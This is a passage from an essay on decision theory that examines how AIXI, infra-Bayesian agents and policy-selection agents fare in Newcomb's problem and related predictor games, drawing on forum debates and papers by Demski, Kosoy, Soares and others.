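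*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, written later in 2025 by a team mostly from Google that included Hutter, presents a larger theory of this kind. Its agents' hypotheses are "universes" that contain the agent, its surroundings and any other agents. Such an agent reasons evidentially, so in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy, it expects the copy to make the same choice and has reason to cooperate. Lewis argued that a Prisoner's Dilemma is a pair of Newcomb problems, and by that argument cooperating corresponds to one-boxing.

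The paper also gives a reason why such links need not make a universe's description longer. A universe in which two agents share part of their design has a shorter description than one in which they share nothing, because the same code can serve for both. Weighting universes by simplicity therefore always leads the agent to expect some connection between its own behavior and its surroundings. A link between the forecast and the choice seemed to require an extra clause for ordinary AIXI, but a predictor that consults the program of one of these agents can share that program with the agent, so the link may shorten the description.

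That would favor one-boxing, but the theorem proves only that the connection is greater than zero, which may not be enough. With the usual prizes, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff only if the probability of a full box is more than 0.001 higher after one-boxing than after two-boxing. The main result on behavior is that if the agents' hypotheses contain the true universe, their play approaches a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent does almost as well as it can by its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices relate to those of others. But those beliefs can still be wrong about a choice that the agent never makes, such as one-boxing for an agent that always takes both boxes.

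### Judging a policy by its worst case

All these agents except ordinary AIXI against an oracle can, in principle, have the true world among their hypotheses. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and a collaborator known as Diffractor introduced in 2020, does not require this. A real agent is smaller than the world that contains it, so it cannot have a complete description of that world. An infra-Bayesian agent can therefore leave some questions open without assigning probabilities to the answers, which is called Knightian uncertainty. It judges each policy by the worst result its hypotheses allow, and picks the policy whose worst result is best.

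In the version that Aryal and colleagues programmed, a hypothesis is a set of evaluators. Each evaluator consists of a probability distribution μ over possible histories, a scale factor c and an offset b. It values a policy with reward f at:

c × (expected value of f under μ) + b

When an observation rules out some histories, an ordinary Bayesian agent ignores the rewards it would have received in them. The infra-Bayesian agent adds those rewards to the offset instead. This is meant to keep the plan that looked best beforehand from looking worse halfway through. In principle, it could keep an agent to one-boxing even after the agent had seen the money, but Aryal and colleagues tested only the opaque-box version.

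Their Newcomb experiment used small prizes, with $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one. The agent chose a probability q of taking one box. A predictor with accuracy α, from 0.5 to 1, read this policy and forecast one-boxing with probability q × (2α − 1) + (1 − α). At an accuracy of 1, it forecast one-boxing exactly as often as the agent one-boxed, and at 0.5 it guessed at random. The average reward works out as:

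11 − 10α + q × (20α − 11)

| Predictor's accuracy (α) | Always one-boxing | Always two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $5.00 | $6.00 |
| 0.55 | $5.50 | $5.50 |
| 0.75 | $7.50 | $3.50 |
| 1 | $10.00 | $1.00 |

One-boxing becomes the better policy when the predictor's accuracy exceeds 0.55, which is also Lewis's threshold when the small prize is a tenth of the large one. In results averaged over 1,000 episodes at each accuracy, the infra-Bayesian agent consistently chose the better policy. Aryal and colleagues report that the same approach found the best policies in Death in Damascus and in a coordination game, including policies that require the agent to randomize.

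Bell and colleagues' simple learners ended up two-boxing against a perfectly accurate predictor of this kind. Those learners learned only from experience, whereas Aryal and colleagues gave their agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn. Their experiment shows that the agent can use a correct model of a predictor, but not that it could discover one, which is the harder problem for AIXI.

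Pessimism probably does not explain the result either. An agent that knows the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy needs only one possible evaluator for each policy, and with only one, the policy's worst case is its expected value. Any agent that compared whole policies using the same model would make the same choice.

Pessimism did matter in a different experiment, where the agent chose between two levers and the better one sometimes carried a rare but disastrous penalty. In one case, 99% of worlds contained this trap, but the Bayesian agent initially believed that only 1% did. Its median loss compared with the best policy was 609.6, while the infra-Bayesian agent's was 9.6. When only 1% of worlds contained the trap and the Bayesian agent had the right probability, the Bayesian agent lost 0.4 and the infra-Bayesian agent lost 39.6.

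In Newcomb's problem, the same caution would favor two-boxing if the agent were unsure how the predictor worked. Suppose the agent considers two possibilities, that the opaque box's contents match its choice or that the box is empty whatever it chooses, and assigns no probabilities to them. The worst result of one-boxing is nothing, and the worst result of two-boxing is the small prize, so the agent takes both boxes. AIXI would take one box in the same position if it gave the first possibility a probability of more than one in a thousand.

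## Whether the smaller payoff counts against AIXI

Suppose AIXI takes both boxes, as the predictor forecast, and gets $1,000. A tiny program that always prints "one box" would have gotten $1,000,000, because any competent predictor can read the program and see what it will choose.

The main advocate of two-boxing in the forum debate expected AIXI to take both boxes and thought its smaller payoff was a fault. He would take one box himself, because being the kind of person who does so is worth a million dollars. An opponent suggested that AIXI might know too much about the world to be facing Newcomb's problem. The advocate asked in reply how it could be good for a decision theory to do worse when its model of the world becomes more realistic.

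### Does computing power do the damage?

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a simpler game in which the better predictor earns less. A human and a powerful program each write a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number they wrote in dollars. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The human cannot simulate the program but has heard that it is a very good predictor, and so writes 9. The program predicts this, so its best reply is 1. Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that extra predictive power can harm an agent.

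AIXI would also write down 1 once it had worked out that the human's number was 9. But this ability harms AIXI only because the human knows about it. A human who had never heard of AIXI might write down 5, and AIXI would then get $5.

In Newcomb's problem, whether extra computing power hurts an agent depends on its decision rule. Drescher's updateless agent takes one box if it cannot simulate the predictor and both if it can, so the extra power costs it $999,000. A causal reasoner takes both boxes and gets $1,000 either way. AIXI does the same if programs that link the opaque box's contents to its action have less than a thousandth of the weight. A weaker agent with the same weights would do no better, so the tiny program gets more because it follows a different rule, not because it is weaker.

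More computing power could still hurt an agent like AIXI by changing the weights of its hypotheses. Suppose AIXItl has watched a predictor that is wrong about one player in a hundred. If AIXItl's time limit is too short to run the predictor's method, it may have no hypothesis that can predict the mistakes, and a short action-linked program may keep enough weight for AIXItl to take one box. With a longer limit, AIXItl can consider a program that contains the method. After enough mistakes, this program has nearly all the weight and AIXItl takes both boxes. If the predictor forecasts AIXItl correctly in both cases, AIXItl gets $999,000 less with the longer limit.

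### Choosing when the box is already empty

AIXI's defenders can answer that it was choosing between a thousand dollars and nothing, because the box was already empty. The tiny program faced a full box, and a two-boxer in its place would have left with $1,001,000. On this view, the predictor gave the two agents different opportunities, so comparing their winnings does not show which chose better.

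Schwarz takes this side in *On Functional Decision Theory*, for the case where both boxes are transparent. He is criticizing Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), in which they count higher winnings in favor of a theory. Their theory tells an agent to treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and to ask which output would have the best result. In Newcomb's problem, this leads the agent to take one box.

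The participant who compared AIXI to Superman made a similar defense. Superman can see into the opaque box with his X-ray vision, and he takes both boxes whatever he sees. The predictor knows this and leaves the opaque box empty. The advocate of two-boxing objected that Superman must be deciding wrongly, because he always gets $1,000 and never a million. The participant answered that Superman faces an entirely different problem from an ordinary chooser.

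*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) lists the conditions a case must meet to count as Newcomb's problem. One is that nothing the chooser knows should affect her probability that the forecast is correct, given her choice. When Superman sees that the opaque box is empty, that probability is 1 if he takes both boxes and 0 if he takes one, so the condition fails. It also fails for an AIXI that has worked out the forecast. Superman would still be richer, though, if he were disposed to leave the $1,000 behind when he sees $1 million in the opaque box.

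Neal recommends taking both boxes in realistic cases that meet the conditions, where the predictor is fairly good but not nearly perfect. He makes an exception for a nearly perfect predictor of human choices, which he thinks would have to simulate the chooser's thoughts. In that case he, like Aaronson, recommends one-boxing, because the chooser might be the simulation. The exception does not apply to AIXI, because a computable predictor that predicts AIXI correctly does so without running a copy of it.

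Superman could also close his eyes, much as the evidential agents that Everitt and colleagues programmed choose not to look inside the box. AIXI cannot choose not to calculate, because its formula uses the output of every program that fits its history. If it treats the box's contents as fixed, it also has no reason to avoid calculating, since it estimates that knowing the forecast won't reduce its payoff.

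Judging agents by their winnings alone has uncomfortable results in other cases. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* discusses a case in which an agent sees two transparent boxes, with a live bomb in the left one. Taking the right box costs a small fee. A predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb there because it forecast that the agent would take the right box on seeing a bomb. Functional decision theory recommends the left box, because agents who would take it even on seeing a bomb almost never find one there and so save the fee. Anyone who thinks this agent should pay the fee has some reason to excuse AIXI, which also acts on what it knows about the box in front of it.

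### What would make the problem fair?

No agent can do well in every possible problem, since a problem could punish every agent except those that choose by alphabetical order. Chris Leong discusses how to set such cases aside in the forum post *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem*. He uses a test from the paper on functional decision theory, under which payoffs may depend on what the agent decides but not on how it reaches the decision. Newcomb's problem passes because the forecast depends only on the decision.

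Leong doubted that the "agent simulates predictor" problem passes the test, because the predictor can reliably forecast only agents that are simple enough. Conservative Finite Omega clearly fails, because a one-boxer gets a million if it decides quickly but nothing if its calculation runs past the predictor's time limit.

A predictor that proves what AIXI's formula recommends could do better. Versions of AIXI defined on different universal machines might choose differently, some one-boxing and others two-boxing. If the predictor can work out each version's choice, every one-boxer gets a million and every two-boxer gets a thousand. The problem is then fair between these versions, even though all of them can simulate the predictor. It no longer rewards ignorance, since the one-boxers have as much computing power as the two-boxers. But no computable predictor can work out the choice for every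 universal machine and every history, so the problem is fair only within a limited group of versions.

Someone replied to Leong that the "agent simulates predictor" problem looks fair as part of a long series. If the predictor is a logical inductor, a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it calculates, it will eventually learn any steady policy, whatever source code produces that policy. Another participant had defined three classes of fair problems for updateless agents, but "agent simulates predictor" belonged to none of them. A third saw little use in defining a class that leaves the problem out, and preferred to look for the decision theory with the best trade-offs across the problems that agents will actually face. Leong accepted that agents have to cope with unfair problems, and noted that in some games being too rational gives the other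 players a reason to get rid of you.

Vanessa Kosoy raised a more basic doubt in the comments on *Formalising decision theory is hard* (Finnveden, 2019). She thought that making a predictor weaker and weaker eventually leads to an absurd case, and perhaps becomes absurd well before that. She had once joked about a "predictor" for the Prisoner's Dilemma that consists of one line of code, which always defects, and a note claiming that it defects only because it knows its opponent will. The equivalent in Newcomb's problem would always leave the opaque box empty and claim to have foreseen two-boxing. It would be right about a two-boxing AIXI, but AIXI would lose nothing by two-boxing, because the box would be empty either way.

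Unlike this predictor, a real one would have filled the box if AIXI's formula had yielded one-boxing. The charge against AIXI depends entirely on that difference, but AIXI cannot observe it in a single game because it finds an empty box and collects $1,000 with either predictor.

### Fixing a policy before calculating the forecast

An agent that takes both boxes because it knows the forecast might do better by settling its response beforehand. Soares and Fallenstein defend this approach, which they call policy selection. The agent chooses the best rule for turning observations into actions, then observes, and then follows the rule.

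In one example, a blackmailer can release a virus that will cost an agent $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. He will release it only if he is confident that the agent will pay. An agent that decides after the release will pay, because $100 million is the smaller loss, but one that compares policies beforehand will refuse, because the blackmailer won't release the virus if he foresees refusal.

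AIXI already compares whole policies, but this does not help it here because its environment programs receive only its actions. None of them can contain a blackmailer who responds to what AIXI would have done in a situation that never arose. An agent that simulates its predictor raises a further difficulty, because it calculates the forecast rather than observing it.

In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), Abram Demski proposes treating the result of a long calculation like an observation. His agent runs a logical inductor for a short time and uses its rough beliefs to choose a policy, which is a program that takes the inductor's later, better beliefs and returns an action.

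Suppose the agent can run its inductor for a million stages and the predictor can run one for a thousand. The agent chooses its policy at stage 20, about the logarithm of a million to base 2. (These numbers are only an illustration, since Demski's results describe what happens as the number of stages grows without limit.) The steps are then:

1. At stage 20, the agent does not yet know the forecast, but it expects the predictor to foresee whatever policy it chooses. "Take one box, whatever I calculate later" therefore looks best.
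2. The predictor repeats the agent's first 20 stages, finds this policy, and fills the box.
3. By stage 1,000,000, the agent knows that the box is full. It still takes only that box, because the policy requires it.

If the predictor fills the box whenever the probability of one-boxing is at least 95%, the agent can do slightly better by taking one box 95% of the time and both boxes otherwise, for an average of $1,000,050.

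On this account, there is no single correct answer to what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. At stage 20, the agent expects a full box if it adopts a one-boxing policy. At stage 1,000,000, a two-boxing agent knows that its box is empty and would have stayed empty whatever it had chosen. Demski thinks that neither stage gives the uniquely right answer, though some stages give answers closer to what people intuitively mean by the question. The charge against AIXI relies on the answer from the early stage, and the defense relies on the answer from the late stage.

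### How early is early enough?

Someone has to decide when the agent should choose its policy. Its beliefs are too chaotic to support a sensible policy if it chooses too early, and it already knows the forecast if it chooses too late. Demski offers no principle for finding the right moment and calls the method a "dirty trick". The method also commits the agent to a policy that it may later have good reason to regret.

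One commenter suggested looking for such problems at the start and deciding on a response as soon as one appears. Demski answered that the inductor's first beliefs are too poor for it to recognize them. Another commenter suggested adding an intermediate stage, in which the inductor would decide very early how it should later choose the policy. Martín Soto replied that the inductor would still make that first choice while knowing very little. In his view, no general method can remove the trade-off between choosing before the agent has learned enough and choosing after it has learned too much. An agent could be sure of learning only the right things if it already knew which they were or happened to start with the right beliefs.

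### A mistake, or a matter of discounting?

Demski and Kosoy disagreed about whether an agent that takes both boxes needs a remedy. In the comments on Finnveden's post, they considered a weak predictor that learns from the agent's past choices. Kosoy expected the agent to learn to one-box, because the predictor would then fill the opaque box in later rounds. Demski then imagined an agent that discounts the future so steeply that it values $1,000 now above $1 million in the next round. This agent takes both boxes in every round, but would prefer to have been an agent that predictably takes one.

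Kosoy saw no mistake in this. In her view, the agent sacrifices its future for an immediate gain because it prefers to. Demski did not think discounting was the real explanation, and asked her to suppose that the predictor is probably right even in the first round.

Their disagreement is easier to see with numbers. Suppose a dollar in the next round is worth 0.0005 dollars now. The present value of a long series of games is then roughly:

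| Predictor | Always one-boxing | Always two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the first box empty, then copies the last choice | $500 | $1,000 |
| Is right from the first round | $1,000,500 | $1,000 |

Kosoy's answer is correct for the first predictor, and Demski accepted this. With the second predictor, the one-boxer has more money from the first round onward, so impatience cannot justify two-boxing. Kosoy doubted that a much weaker predictor could be right so early, because the agent could work out the prediction and defy it. Demski replied that the agent could do this but has no reason to.

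AIXI's case is closer to the second row. If the choice of boxes is its last decision, it has no later rounds to discount, and a predictor that has reasoned correctly about its formula is right the first time. Impatience therefore doesn't explain why AIXI gets only $1,000. If AIXI is making a mistake, it is that AIXI treats the forecast as settled when comparing its actions.

By the end of the exchange, Kosoy found it reasonable that an agent might decide early enough for a weak predictor to simulate it. She described a predictor that can simulate the agent as long as the agent runs no programs that need a lot of computation. The agent could then learn the hypothesis that the predictor cooperates whenever the agent cooperates and avoids such programs. Cooperation corresponds to one-boxing, so the agent would learn both to one-box and to avoid the calculations that make it unpredictable.

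### Could AIXI adopt the remedy?

AIXI could not learn Kosoy's hypothesis, because the hypothesis requires that running a program can have side effects, and AIXI's environment programs depend on its actions but not on its calculations. AIXI also has no alternative way of thinking that would take less computation. In the terms of *Embedded Agency*, AIXI is a traditional agent that acts on its environment from outside and does not need to reason about its own internal parts.

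A designer could instead add a short computable rule that runs before AIXI's formula. The rule would check for a predictor of this kind and, if it found one, commit the agent to taking one box. Otherwise, the agent would follow AIXI's formula. A computable predictor could read the rule and fill the box. But if AIXI's weights favor two-boxing, this agent would not be AIXI, because AIXI by definition takes the action with the highest expected reward.

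An agent that one-boxes would still be very close to AIXI. If this is the agent's last decision, one-boxing costs it at most $1,000 by AIXI's estimate, or 0.000999 of the largest payoff, so one-boxing is epsilon-optimal for an epsilon of 0.001. An agent could follow the early rule, receive a million dollars, and still satisfy Leike and Hutter's definition of a near-optimal policy.

An agent can take one box and still fit AIXI's definition if its universal machine is changed to one that encodes the link between choice and contents in very few bits. The designer has then in effect selected the policy before AIXI calculates anything. Changing the machine has the same drawback as Demski's method, because the designer must know in advance which links AIXI should believe in. It also fails when the boxes are transparent, because seeing the million rules out programs that link the contents to the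 action, however short they are.

Researchers have usually given a new name to an agent that chooses differently from AIXI. For example, *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023) presents Self-AIXI as an alternative to AIXI. Self-AIXI learns to predict its own actions instead of relying on exhaustive planning as AIXI does.

AIXI might also build such an agent itself, if it could construct a successor. Soares and Fallenstein show that a causal reasoner who expects to play a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself will change its own program before the copying so that both versions cooperate. If it first gets the chance after the copying, it won't make the change, because it regards the copy's behavior as independent of its own.

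An AIXI that gives action-linked programs almost no weight would reason the same way. It would pay for a one-boxing successor if it expected a predictor to inspect the successor before filling the box. If the predictor had already made its forecast from AIXI's formula, AIXI would build a successor that takes both boxes.
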